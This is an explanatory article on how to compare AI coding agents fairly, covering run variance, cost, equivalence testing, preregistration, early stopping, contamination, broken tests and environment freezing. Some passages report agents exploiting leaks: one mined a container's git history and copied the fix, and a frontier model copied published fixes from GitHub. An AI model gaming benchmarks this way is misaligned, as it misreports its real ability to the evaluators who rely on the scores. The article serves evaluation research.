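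Three attempts were enough to find a better program, even though comparing agents on three runs each often puts the weaker agent ahead. Choosing a program only requires an accurate score for each finished program, and the scoring error is about twenty times smaller than the typical spread between runs. Ranking agents requires estimating each agent's average over all the programs it might write, and three runs are too few to do that precisely when runs differ this much.

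The researchers devised this policy after scoring the runs, so the gain still needs testing on new runs. On flights from the following year, the benefit of three attempts over one fell to 0.0022.

### Equal runs or equal cost

An agent that wins when each agent gets one run may lose when both have the same budget. On the flight-delay task, a single run with GLM-5.3 had a median AUC of 0.7482, compared with 0.7385 for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. But keeping the best of three compliant Flash runs gave 0.7473, nearly the same as one run of GLM-5.3. At list prices, three Flash runs cost about $1.90 and one GLM-5.3 run about $9.50.

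The harness can affect cost as much as the model's price does. In part of the study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 a run in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of the gap arose because the hosting service charged less for cached input, and it cached nearly all of pi's input but little of Claude Code's. Claude Code's caching worked well with two other models on the same service, so the 23-fold gap isn't a general property of either harness. A claim about cost should therefore state the hosting service, the date of the prices and the treatment of cached input, and should include the cost of failed runs.

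Retries can also be hidden inside an agent. If one harness tries a task five times and submits its best answer while another tries once, equal numbers of runs don't mean equal numbers of attempts. Conn cites Kapoor and colleagues (2025) on how such repeated sampling can distort comparisons between agents.

Sometimes cost is the main result. In Conn's case study, revised instructions for a coding agent cut the cost of an evaluation from $4.18 to $1.75 (p = 0.008). The score rose from 36.46 to 42.36 percent, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.326). The evidence supports the claim that the agent was cheaper to run with the revised instructions, but not that it performed better. It doesn't yet support the claim that the agent was cheaper and no worse, because that requires a limit on how much worse would be acceptable.

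### The smallest difference that matters

That limit should come from the decision at hand. Suppose a team gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month, and each failure costs $30 in staff time. A rival agent costs $0.60 more per run, or $600 a month. Each percentage point of extra success prevents ten failures and saves $300, so the rival has to be at least two points better to cover its extra cost. This calculation assumes that a one-point gain on the benchmark means a one-point gain on the team's own tasks, which the team should check.

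A large enough test can find differences far below such a threshold. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 0.1-point gain, which may be statistically significant without justifying a switch. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise planning a study around the smallest difference that would change a decision. Planning around the biggest gap in earlier data tends to make the study too small, because the biggest of several observed gaps is usually partly luck.

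The measure can also be a poor match for the decision. In one example, two finished programs have AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, and an imaginary team gets a million cases a month, of which 10,000 are positive. The program with the higher AUC finds more positives if the team can review 20,000 cases (1,351 against 1,287), but fewer if it can review only 5,000 (562 against 603).

### Better, no worse or about the same

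Let Δ be A's pass@1 minus B's, and let m be the smallest difference that matters, called the margin. A study can then try to show one of these:

- **Superiority:** A is better than B, so Δ > 0.
- **Non-inferiority:** A is not worse than B by as much as the margin, so Δ > −m. This is usually the useful claim for a cheaper or faster agent.
- **Equivalence:** neither agent is better by as much as the margin, so −m < Δ < m.

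Suppose the margin is three points and the confidence interval for Δ runs from −1 to +5. A is non-inferior, since the whole interval lies above −3. The study has not shown superiority, because the interval includes zero. It has not shown equivalence either, because A might be five points better, which is more than the margin allows.

Two agents can also be equivalent even when the difference between them is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, well inside the ten-point margin.

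A non-significant result is not evidence of equivalence, since a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two agents. Singh (2026), in *DreamBench-SWE*, compared two memory systems for coding agents, which succeeded in 95 and 89 of 180 runs (p = 0.518). A rough 95 percent interval for the difference, treating all the runs as independent, goes from 7 points in favour of the system with 89 successes to 14 points in favour of the one with 95. Singh reports that the study failed to find a difference between the systems, rather than that they are equivalent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, likewise warn against treating a non-significant difference between neighbouring entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard as evidence of equivalence.

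The standard way to show equivalence is to run two one-sided tests (TOST). The first tests whether the data rule out Δ ≤ −m, and the second whether they rule out Δ ≥ m. If both reject at the 5 percent level, the agents count as equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent error at one end.

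A study with few tasks has a wide confidence interval, so its small size can't by itself produce a finding of equivalence. Halving the margin takes about four times as many tasks. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

### Do context files help?

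In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) used an equivalence test to study context files such as AGENTS.md, which many developers keep in their repositories to give agents coding conventions and advice. Khatri gave 15 tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and 17 to Codex with GPT-5.5, all from three Python repositories. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times with no context file, three times with the full file in its instructions, and three times with a wiki it could consult.

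| Context | Claude Code, runs passed | Codex, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki | 55.6% | 52.9% |

A test for any difference between the three conditions gave p-values of 1.00 for Claude Code and 0.66 for Codex. These results are weak evidence that context makes no difference, because in Khatri's simulations a study with 17 tasks and three repeats would detect a true effect as large as 30 points only 57 percent of the time.

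For the equivalence test, Khatri averaged the three repeats of each task, took the differences between conditions and resampled the tasks 10,000 times. The resulting 95 percent intervals, which are stricter than the usual 90 percent, were within 10 points of zero for Claude Code and within 15 for Codex. These intervals are more informative than the p-values because they are evidence against a large benefit or harm. They don't rule out a gain of five points, which many teams would want.

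Even the 10-point limit is less secure than it looks. Most tasks passed every time or failed every time under all three conditions, so their differences were zero and the intervals were narrow. A different set of 15 tasks might have included more with mixed results. Khatri describes the result as "not a powered equivalence claim" and estimates that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The two agents also have different margins, which suggests that the margins were derived from the data.

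Anyone who sets the equivalence margin after seeing the interval can choose one wide enough for the test to succeed. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call tools, includes an equivalence test with a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. The paper labels the test exploratory for that reason.

### What to fix in advance

Preregistration means recording the plan, with a date, before seeing any results. Researchers can still run other analyses later, but readers can tell them apart from the planned ones.

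The plan should name one primary metric that the team will use to decide which agent is better. If two equally good agents are compared on five independent measures, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, recommended giving one measure priority and using the others as an informal check. The results can still include success, cost and speed.

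Rules for excluding runs can also determine which agent wins. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and crashes on 10. Its score is 60 percent if crashes count as failures and 67 percent if the team drops them, so it could finish below or above a rival that scores 63 percent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report their main results under four exclusion rules. The spread between the agents' averages hardly changed, but the best score was 0.8293 with every run included and 0.7695 with rule-breaking runs excluded.

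The analysis plan should cover how to combine repeated runs, which test to use and what to do if a planned comparison cannot be run. In a preregistered follow-up to *DreamBench-SWE*, Singh planned six comparisons with an agent that had no memory system, but only three could be run. Singh assigned the other three a p-value of 1 instead of dropping them, which kept the correction for multiple tests as strict as planned.

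Unplanned findings can still be worth reporting. While investigating how the agents worked, Khatri noticed that Claude Code finished about 24 percent faster on one repository when given its context file, which warned that the full test suite was slow. Khatri kept this finding out of the main tests.

The central part of a plan for the team with the $30 failures might read: "Agent A has a higher pass@1 than agent B on these 500 tasks, and we will switch only if the estimated lead is at least two points. Each agent attempts every task five times. Crashes, timeouts and runs that break the rules count as failures. We will calculate a 95 percent interval for the average difference per task. Nobody will look at the scores until every run has finished."

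### Stopping early

The last sentence of that plan is there because repeated checks make false positives more likely. Suppose two agents are equally good, and a team tests for a difference halfway through the tasks and again at the end. The first test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. If it finds nothing, the second test could still produce one, so the total risk rises to 8 percent. Pocock calculated the risk for larger numbers of equally spaced checks, and the stricter threshold that would bring it back to 5 percent.

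| Number of checks | Risk of a false positive at p < 0.05 | Threshold that restores 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

A team that runs 500 tasks and tests for significance after every 50 has nearly a one in five chance of declaring a winner between two equally good agents. In an example from Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (2010), testing after every observation, up to 150, gives a false positive 26.1 percent of the time.

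Sequential methods allow early stopping without this problem. In Pocock's version, the team fixes the number of checks in advance and uses the stricter threshold at each one. He applied it to a cancer trial with five checks, in which tumours responded in 34 percent of patients on one treatment and 53 percent on the other. The final p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test but was above the threshold of 0.0158. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

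O'Brien–Fleming boundaries are very strict at the early checks and close to the ordinary threshold at the last one. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early check with these boundaries raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519. Anytime-valid methods, described in the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), instead let a team check after every result.

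Arviv and colleagues use Pocock's approach to compare AI models in batches of 100 examples. A team can stop when the difference is significant, when it falls within an equivalence margin, or when a useful difference has become unlikely. The method assumes independent observations, so in a comparison of coding agents each batch should contain new tasks with all their repeats, rather than another run of the old tasks.

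A team can also stop when its estimate is precise enough, whichever agent is ahead. This is much less likely to create a false winner, because a lucky lead doesn't trigger the stop. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested such a rule at the UK AI Security Institute in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten repeats each. It cut the planned trials by 57 to 97 percent and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. These were scores of single models on questions and writing tasks, so the reduction may differ when comparing two coding agents. Pilditch also recommends putting the items in random order. If a benchmark lists its tasks by repository, a team that stops early may have tested the agents on only a few projects.

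## Choosing tasks that can separate the agents

The difference between two agents' pass@1 scores is the average, over all tasks, of the difference between their chances of solving each one. A task contributes nothing if it is so easy that both agents always solve it, or if its tests are so faulty that neither can pass. A task can also contribute a difference that is unrelated to skill, for example because one model's training data included the solution. A benchmark of 500 tasks may therefore contain far fewer that help show which agent is better.

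### Solutions seen in training

Contamination occurs when an agent has access to a task's solution or tests before or during the run. Suppose agents A and B can each solve half of a benchmark's tasks, but A's model has also memorised the solutions to a random 20 percent. A solves all of those and half of the other 80 percent, so it scores 60 percent to B's 50 even though it is no more skilled.

More runs only make this false result look more certain. If the benchmark has 500 tasks, and each agent has a 50% chance of solving any task it hasn't memorised, A's ten-point lead is 3.3 standard errors after one full pass and 10.5 after ten.

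Memorising a random share c of the tasks adds c(1 − s) to the score of an agent that would otherwise solve a share s, because memory only helps on tasks the agent would have failed. The same amount of memorisation therefore helps a weak agent more than a strong one. If both agents have memorised the same fifth of the tasks, true scores of 50% and 40% become 60% and 52%, and the lead shrinks from 10 points to 8.

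In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked for memorised solutions in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the published fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to question each model for details. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

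All three models could reproduce some original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 was given the ID and part of the title of the Django login task described earlier, and it named the right file and function and produced the same two lines that the original fix added. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected rule for checking usernames from a task's ID alone.

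These examples show that the models had been trained on some of the solutions. But OpenAI did not publish how many solutions each model could reproduce, so nobody can use the audit to correct a comparison between the models. A model may also reproduce a fix when prompted for it but not use it in an ordinary run.

GPT-5.2 provided more direct evidence by solving 31 of the benchmark's tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark.

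Renaming the variables and functions in a task can also reveal memorisation, since a remembered solution uses the old names. *ALIAS* (2026) reports such a test on 90 tasks in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems should behave. With a grader that checked for particular names, renaming made Opus 4.8 fail 15 tasks it had passed and pass two it had failed. With a grader that checked behaviour, the figures were nine and three. If renaming were equally likely to change a result in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 2 would occur about 0.2 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15 percent of the time. The evidence of memorisation is therefore much weaker with the grader that checked behaviour.

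### Solutions within reach during a run

A model that has never seen a fix may still find it while working, because the agent's container sometimes holds later commits (saved changes to the code), including the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this leak in the public containers of SWE-bench Pro, where an ordinary command such as `git log -p` can reveal the solution. Users reported the same problem in the original SWE-bench in 2025.

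*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that used the history this way when asked to repair a security bug in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent searched the history for a related issue number, found a commit containing the exact change it needed, and copied it almost line for line. The benchmark's normal setup prevents this by deleting the history and starting a new one that contains only the buggy version. Deleting only the later commits would be less safe, because an old commit can contain the answer when a bug has come back after an earlier fix.

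The leak may help some agents more than others. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in the OpenClaw harness on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, before and after removing the later commits. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. On these figures, testing in the leaky containers would have overstated Opus 4.7's lead over Qwen 3.6-flash by six points.

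Each of these scores came from a single pass. If the commits had made no difference, the chance of none of the eight models improving would be about 1 in 250, ignoring ties, so the leak almost certainly raised some scores. The six-point difference between Opus 4.7's loss and Qwen's is less certain, because it has a standard error of four points if each pass has a standard deviation of two.

The public web is another source of solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied published fixes verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so it could do about two thirds by itself. Some of the 114 failures may be run-to-run variation, because rerunning only the tasks an agent has solved can lower its score but not raise it.

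A fairer test repeats the failed tasks as well. Dan and colleagues cite a parallel project, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which blocked the leaks. It found that 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. If the leaks had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. Giving both agents the same web access doesn't solve the problem, since one agent may look for the published fix and the other may not.

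### Tests that reject correct work

The other half of OpenAI's February audit was the review, mentioned earlier, that found faults in 59.4 percent of 138 tasks. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and an additional team checked any fault that they reported. The faults fell into three groups:

- In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One issue asked pylint's diagram tool to read Python type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A working solution with a different function name failed as soon as the tests started.
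- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra behaviour. A SymPy task described one of three bugs in a function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed all three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had various other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, so the audit can't show how common faults are in the other 362 tasks. It was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models pass those easily.

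OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro covered all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts. AI agents with access to the repositories then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. The company's estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two.

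In one broken task, the instructions show one space at the start of a line of text but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail. Other faults raise scores. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete work pass.

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after this audit, it called for new benchmarks built by experienced developers specifically for testing models.

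Broken tasks that no agent can solve make a real difference look smaller. Suppose 30 percent of 500 tasks are unsolvable, and A solves 60 percent of the sound tasks while B solves 50 percent. Their scores are 42 and 35 percent, so the true ten-point gap shrinks to seven. The run-to-run error shrinks in the same proportion, so the result is as statistically convincing as one from the 350 sound tasks alone. But the team has paid for 150 useless runs per agent in every pass, and it may make the wrong decision. If it will switch agents only for a gain of at least two points, it would turn down a true gain of 2.5 points, because the measured gain would be 1.75.

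Broken tasks can also make equally capable agents score differently. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, because the training had given them details that the tests required but the task description left out. Suppose 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and A and B each solve half of the sound ones. If A also passes a third of the broken tasks because of its training, and B passes none, A scores 45 percent and B scores 35 percent.

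### How much the unstated details matter

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to find such tasks without human reviewers. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks already classified using earlier evidence, this method flagged 89 percent of the faulty ones and 4 percent of the sound ones. It flagged 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

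In one flagged Django task, the agent has to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters a very large year. The tests require the function to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that isn't in the issue. A fix that returns what the user entered, as Django already did for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

The 30 highest-scoring submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. The flagged tasks could be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for those tasks and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61 percent passed.

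Looser tests will also let some wrong patches through. As a control, the researchers had the model loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the patches that had previously failed then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks the patches the researchers inspected were incomplete. Opus 5.5 both rewrote the tests and served as one of the two judges, which is a weakness in the main result.

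If all the newly passing patches were correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound. For a comparison, the variation in gains between submissions matters more than the average gain. The largest gain exceeds the smallest by 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, while Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the ten best submissions are only 3.6 points apart.

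One repair is to tell the agent the names that the tests expect, but this may reveal how the original developer solved the problem. In the experiments in *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), revealing more names did not consistently raise scores, and the most useful choice of names depended on the model and the benchmark. Revealing names could therefore help one agent more than another.

It can also be hard to tell whether a task description is incomplete or an agent misread it. *TestJack* (2026) counts how many of the models that otherwise solve the task miss a given requirement. If nearly all of them miss it, the description probably doesn't convey it, although different models can misread a description in the same way.

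### When a shared defect changes the order

The common argument that faulty tasks don't matter much because every agent faces the same ones is correct when no agent can solve them and they otherwise resemble the rest. The faults then lower the scores without changing the agents' order. In the example with scores of 42 and 35 percent, they multiply both scores by 0.7.

The reply fails if the faults are concentrated in one kind of task. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are in Python and half in Go, and 60 percent of the Go tasks are unsolvable, which is again 30 percent of the whole benchmark.

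| | Python tasks | Go tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all tasks sound | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| B, all tasks sound | 60% | 65% | 62.5% |
| A, with the broken Go tasks | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| B, with the broken Go tasks | 60% | 26% | 43% |

Both agents faced the same tests, but A wins even though B is better overall, because the faults have removed most of the tasks on which B is stronger. The ranking can also change when one agent has seen more of the solutions than the other, as in the earlier examples.

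Dong and colleagues studied the opposite fault, tests that are too lenient. They rechecked the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified with stricter tests from another project, SWE-ABS. The stricter tests rejected 17.7 percent of the median agent's accepted patches, but the figure ranged from 10.8 to 23.2 percent across agents. Of the 18 pairs of entries that were adjacent in the ranking and not tied, eight swapped places.

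About eight pairs also swapped when the researchers deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random, so the swaps are not strong evidence that bad tests distort the ranking. The neighbours had been so close that almost any change of this size would have reordered them. The stricter tests did, however, reduce the number of agents statistically tied at the top from 23 of the 30 to five. Two agents are thus more likely to keep their order despite such faults when the gap between them is large.

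### Tasks that everyone solves

A task is saturated when all the agents being compared solve it every time. Saturated tasks dilute a difference between agents just as unsolvable ones do. According to Liu and colleagues, the top agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51. Only the other 164 tasks can separate them, so a lead of two points over the whole benchmark is a lead of about six points on those 164.

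The Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks from version 4.0 for saturation. It counts a task as saturated when every model size in every family of the latest generation solves it in five runs out of five. One model's perfect result would be weak evidence of saturation, since a model with an 80 percent chance per run will succeed five times in a row about a third of the time. Requiring perfect results from every model makes the rule much stricter. If six models each had a 90 percent chance per run, all six would get five out of five only about 4 percent of the time. Of the six other tasks the team dropped, two had published solutions, two caused models to refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

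Repairing a benchmark can reveal that it is saturated. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and discarded 89. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 99.4 percent on the remaining 642 tasks, and Fable 5.1 in the same harness scored 99.1 percent, a difference of two tasks.

The team also built a harder set of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30, although the two were tied on the other 591 tasks. But some failures are bad luck, so scoring the same runs again makes the models used to select the tasks look worse than they are. New runs remove that problem, but the set still concentrates on those models' weak points, which may favour a model that wasn't used in the selection.

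When every agent passes a task, scoring how well each one did can sometimes separate them without a harder task. Dong and colleagues reran several Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in which the test measures something, such as a program's speed, but reports only whether it is good enough. On one of them, which asks for faster portfolio calculations, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time. But Opus 5's median program ran 10.9 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure such a quantity, however, and the researchers found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, so the method has limited use for bug fixes.

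Before choosing a benchmark, a team can check how many pairs of agents it has already separated. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that its own benchmark, BOBA-Bench, separated 26 of the 45 pairs among ten models. On two similar benchmarks, SWE-Milestone and SlopCodeBench, the published counts can't separate any two of the top five models. The comparison is a little unfair, because ten models of mixed ability are easier to tell apart than five of the best.

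### Remedies and what they cost

Tasks created after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training data. A comparison needs tasks newer than both models' cutoffs, or one model may have seen them. Projects such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench continually collect new GitHub issues for this purpose. They have to keep adding issues as new models are released, so scores from different months come from different tasks. Recent issues can also have faulty tests, just as old ones can, and an agent with web access may still find the fixes.

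Experts can write new tasks instead of taking them from GitHub. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 published tasks of this kind, set in codebases that the models are unlikely to know well. Scores varied widely, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.3 percent, GPT-6 Astra at 63.7 and Fable 5.1 at 46.5. The main drawback is that expert-written benchmarks tend to be small. With five runs per task, the error margins from run-to-run variation were only 0.4 to 1.9 points, but the margins from the choice of tasks were 3.3 to 5.5 points.

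Keeping tasks private protects them from being used in future training, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent but did not disclose the tasks, how it had vetted them or how other companies' models performed. Private tasks also may not stay private, since testing a hosted model means sending it the tasks.

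For a buyer, the most relevant tasks are usually past bugs from the company's own code. If the code is private, they are also unlikely to be in the training data. Someone has to rebuild the software environment for each bug, remove the later commit history and write tests that accept any correct fix. The bug descriptions may also need more detail. OpenAI notes that developers often settle the details of an open-source fix in long discussions that the original issue leaves out, and the same can happen inside a company. A small set of tasks also gives imprecise results. If an agent solves half of 50 tasks, its solve rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

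Auditing an existing benchmark keeps its size but takes a lot of expert time. For SWE-bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the faults reported in 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. They corrected the instructions rather than changing the tests to fit them. To check each correction, a second engineer who had never seen the original task tried to solve it from the new text alone, and the team kept the change only if that solution passed the tests.

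A smaller team could use a pair of model judges to decide which tasks people should review. Reviewers shouldn't know which agent failed a task. If they look only at agent A's failures, they will find the task faults that hurt A and miss those that hurt B.

The easiest remedy is to report the result twice, with and without the suspect tasks. In the example where A has memorised 20 percent of the tasks, removing those tasks turns a 60 to 50 lead into a 50–50 tie. If the team finds only half of the memorised tasks, A still leads by 55.6 to 50, so a lead that remains after the check could still be due to memorisation. In the example with unsolvable tasks, removing them widens the gap from seven points back to ten.

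Dropping suspect tasks reduces precision somewhat. Going from 500 tasks to 400, for example, increases the standard error by about 12 percent. The list of suspect tasks, like the rules for excluding runs, should be final before anyone sees the scores.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for published scores. Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the organisers did about leaks, and how uncertain the result is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the record would include a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same record for companies' internal benchmarks.

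AI companies already disclose some of this in footnotes. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro when it announced GPT-5.5, and Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its screening had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench benchmarks. But readers can't recalculate a score from a footnote. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits without the labels for individual tasks, so other teams can't remove the tasks its reviewers considered broken.

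## Freezing the environment and the software under test

Even a well-designed task can be a different test for each agent if conditions differ between their runs. A package may get a new release, one machine may have less memory than another, or the company hosting a model may update its servers.

| What can change | How to hold it still |
|---|---|
| Container image (the stored files from which each container starts) | Refer to it by its digest, a code computed from its contents, because a name such as "latest" can later point to different files |
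| Packages downloaded during a run | Fix the exact versions and keep local copies |
| External services, such as websites | Use stored copies, or block the service for both agents |
| Memory, processor and disk | Give both agents the same guaranteed amounts and upper limits |
| Runs sharing a machine | Run the same number at once for both agents, with separate processor cores for each run |
| Time limit | Use the same limit, and check how many runs reach it |
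| Harness | Install an exact version, turn off automatic updates and set every option explicitly |
| Model | Use the most specific name the provider offers, usually one with a date |
| Servers behind a hosted model | Outsiders can't freeze these, so mix the two agents' runs in random order |

### Dependencies that move

A fixed container image does not fully freeze the environment if the agent can download files. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had fixed images, but its tasks also had internet access, so two runs a month apart could install different versions of the same package. In May 2026 the benchmark's maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. According to the release note, nine of the repaired tasks had external dependencies that had changed since the benchmark's original release. Another eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently,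 and the rest had instructions that didn't match their tests.

The release note says that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 "improves by 12.1%", apparently meaning percentage points. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the release, reports changes of up to 12 points among 19 agents tested on both versions. The paper counts 12 tasks with moving dependencies instead of nine, probably because it lets a task belong to several categories.

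The two rankings were very similar (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means an identical order), but some agents moved by up to three places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained over seven points more than the general trend and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Five tasks, repaired mainly by correcting their verifiers, accounted for 62.7 percent of the total change in pass rates, so most of the change did not come from changes in dependencies.

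A broken environment can also raise scores. In the `overfull-hbox` task, a failed build left the verifier without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the repaired verifier rejects. The pass rate fell from 53.3 to 36.7 percent after the repair.

Some faults affect only certain harnesses. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier repair by the AI company Z.ai, which found that Claude Code crashed in containers that lacked a small package called procps. A harness that didn't use procps would not have been affected. Z.ai's environment fixes, including that one, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 percent.

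The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another set of repairs to Terminal-Bench. Laguna's developers stored copies of all external dependencies for seven tasks, because outside servers limited how often they could download, and added retries for unreliable services. They also fixed moving dependencies in nine tasks. Three of those nine are not among the 28 tasks repaired in version 2.1, so the two repaired versions of the benchmark differ.

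Local copies of packages can make valid patches fail if they include only what the reference solution needs. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, built such a store for some Go tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks they tried, but six of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted failed. All six passed once the researchers added the packages those patches used. On one task, patches from three models each added a version of a package that the store lacked. The researchers chose tasks where this was likely to happen, so it is probably much rarer elsewhere. In their main sample, turning off the network during grading did not change the result for any of the 59 accepted Go patches. A safer store holds every version that was available on a chosen date.

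In the same study, Ding and colleagues regraded 1,929 saved attempts at SWE-bench Verified by the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that score well. Rebuilding the container images changed 16 results, or 0.83 percent, but the best version and the order of the system's three variants stayed the same. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the next had solved 87, so a change in about two tasks was unlikely to matter, though it could matter for agents one point apart. The researchers reran only the grading, but an agent working in a changed environment might also write a different patch.

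### Memory limits

Anthropic noticed the effect of memory limits when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of its tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. A container system has one setting for the memory it guarantees and another for the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount specified for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's hosting service let containers exceed their limit briefly.

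Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports an experiment that ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from a strict limit at the specified amount (1x) to no limit. The table shows the two extremes and the 3x setting, where the pattern changed.

| Limit | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
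|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, the extra resources mostly prevented spurious crashes. Scores rose little because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3x, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Runs saved from a crash can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, so more than two points must have come from runs that could now do something new, such as install large packages or run tests that need a lot of memory.

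In one task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some language models begin by installing large Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other language models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The same limit can therefore cause one agent to fail but not another. Equal limits are necessary for a fair comparison, but the result applies only to limits of about that size.

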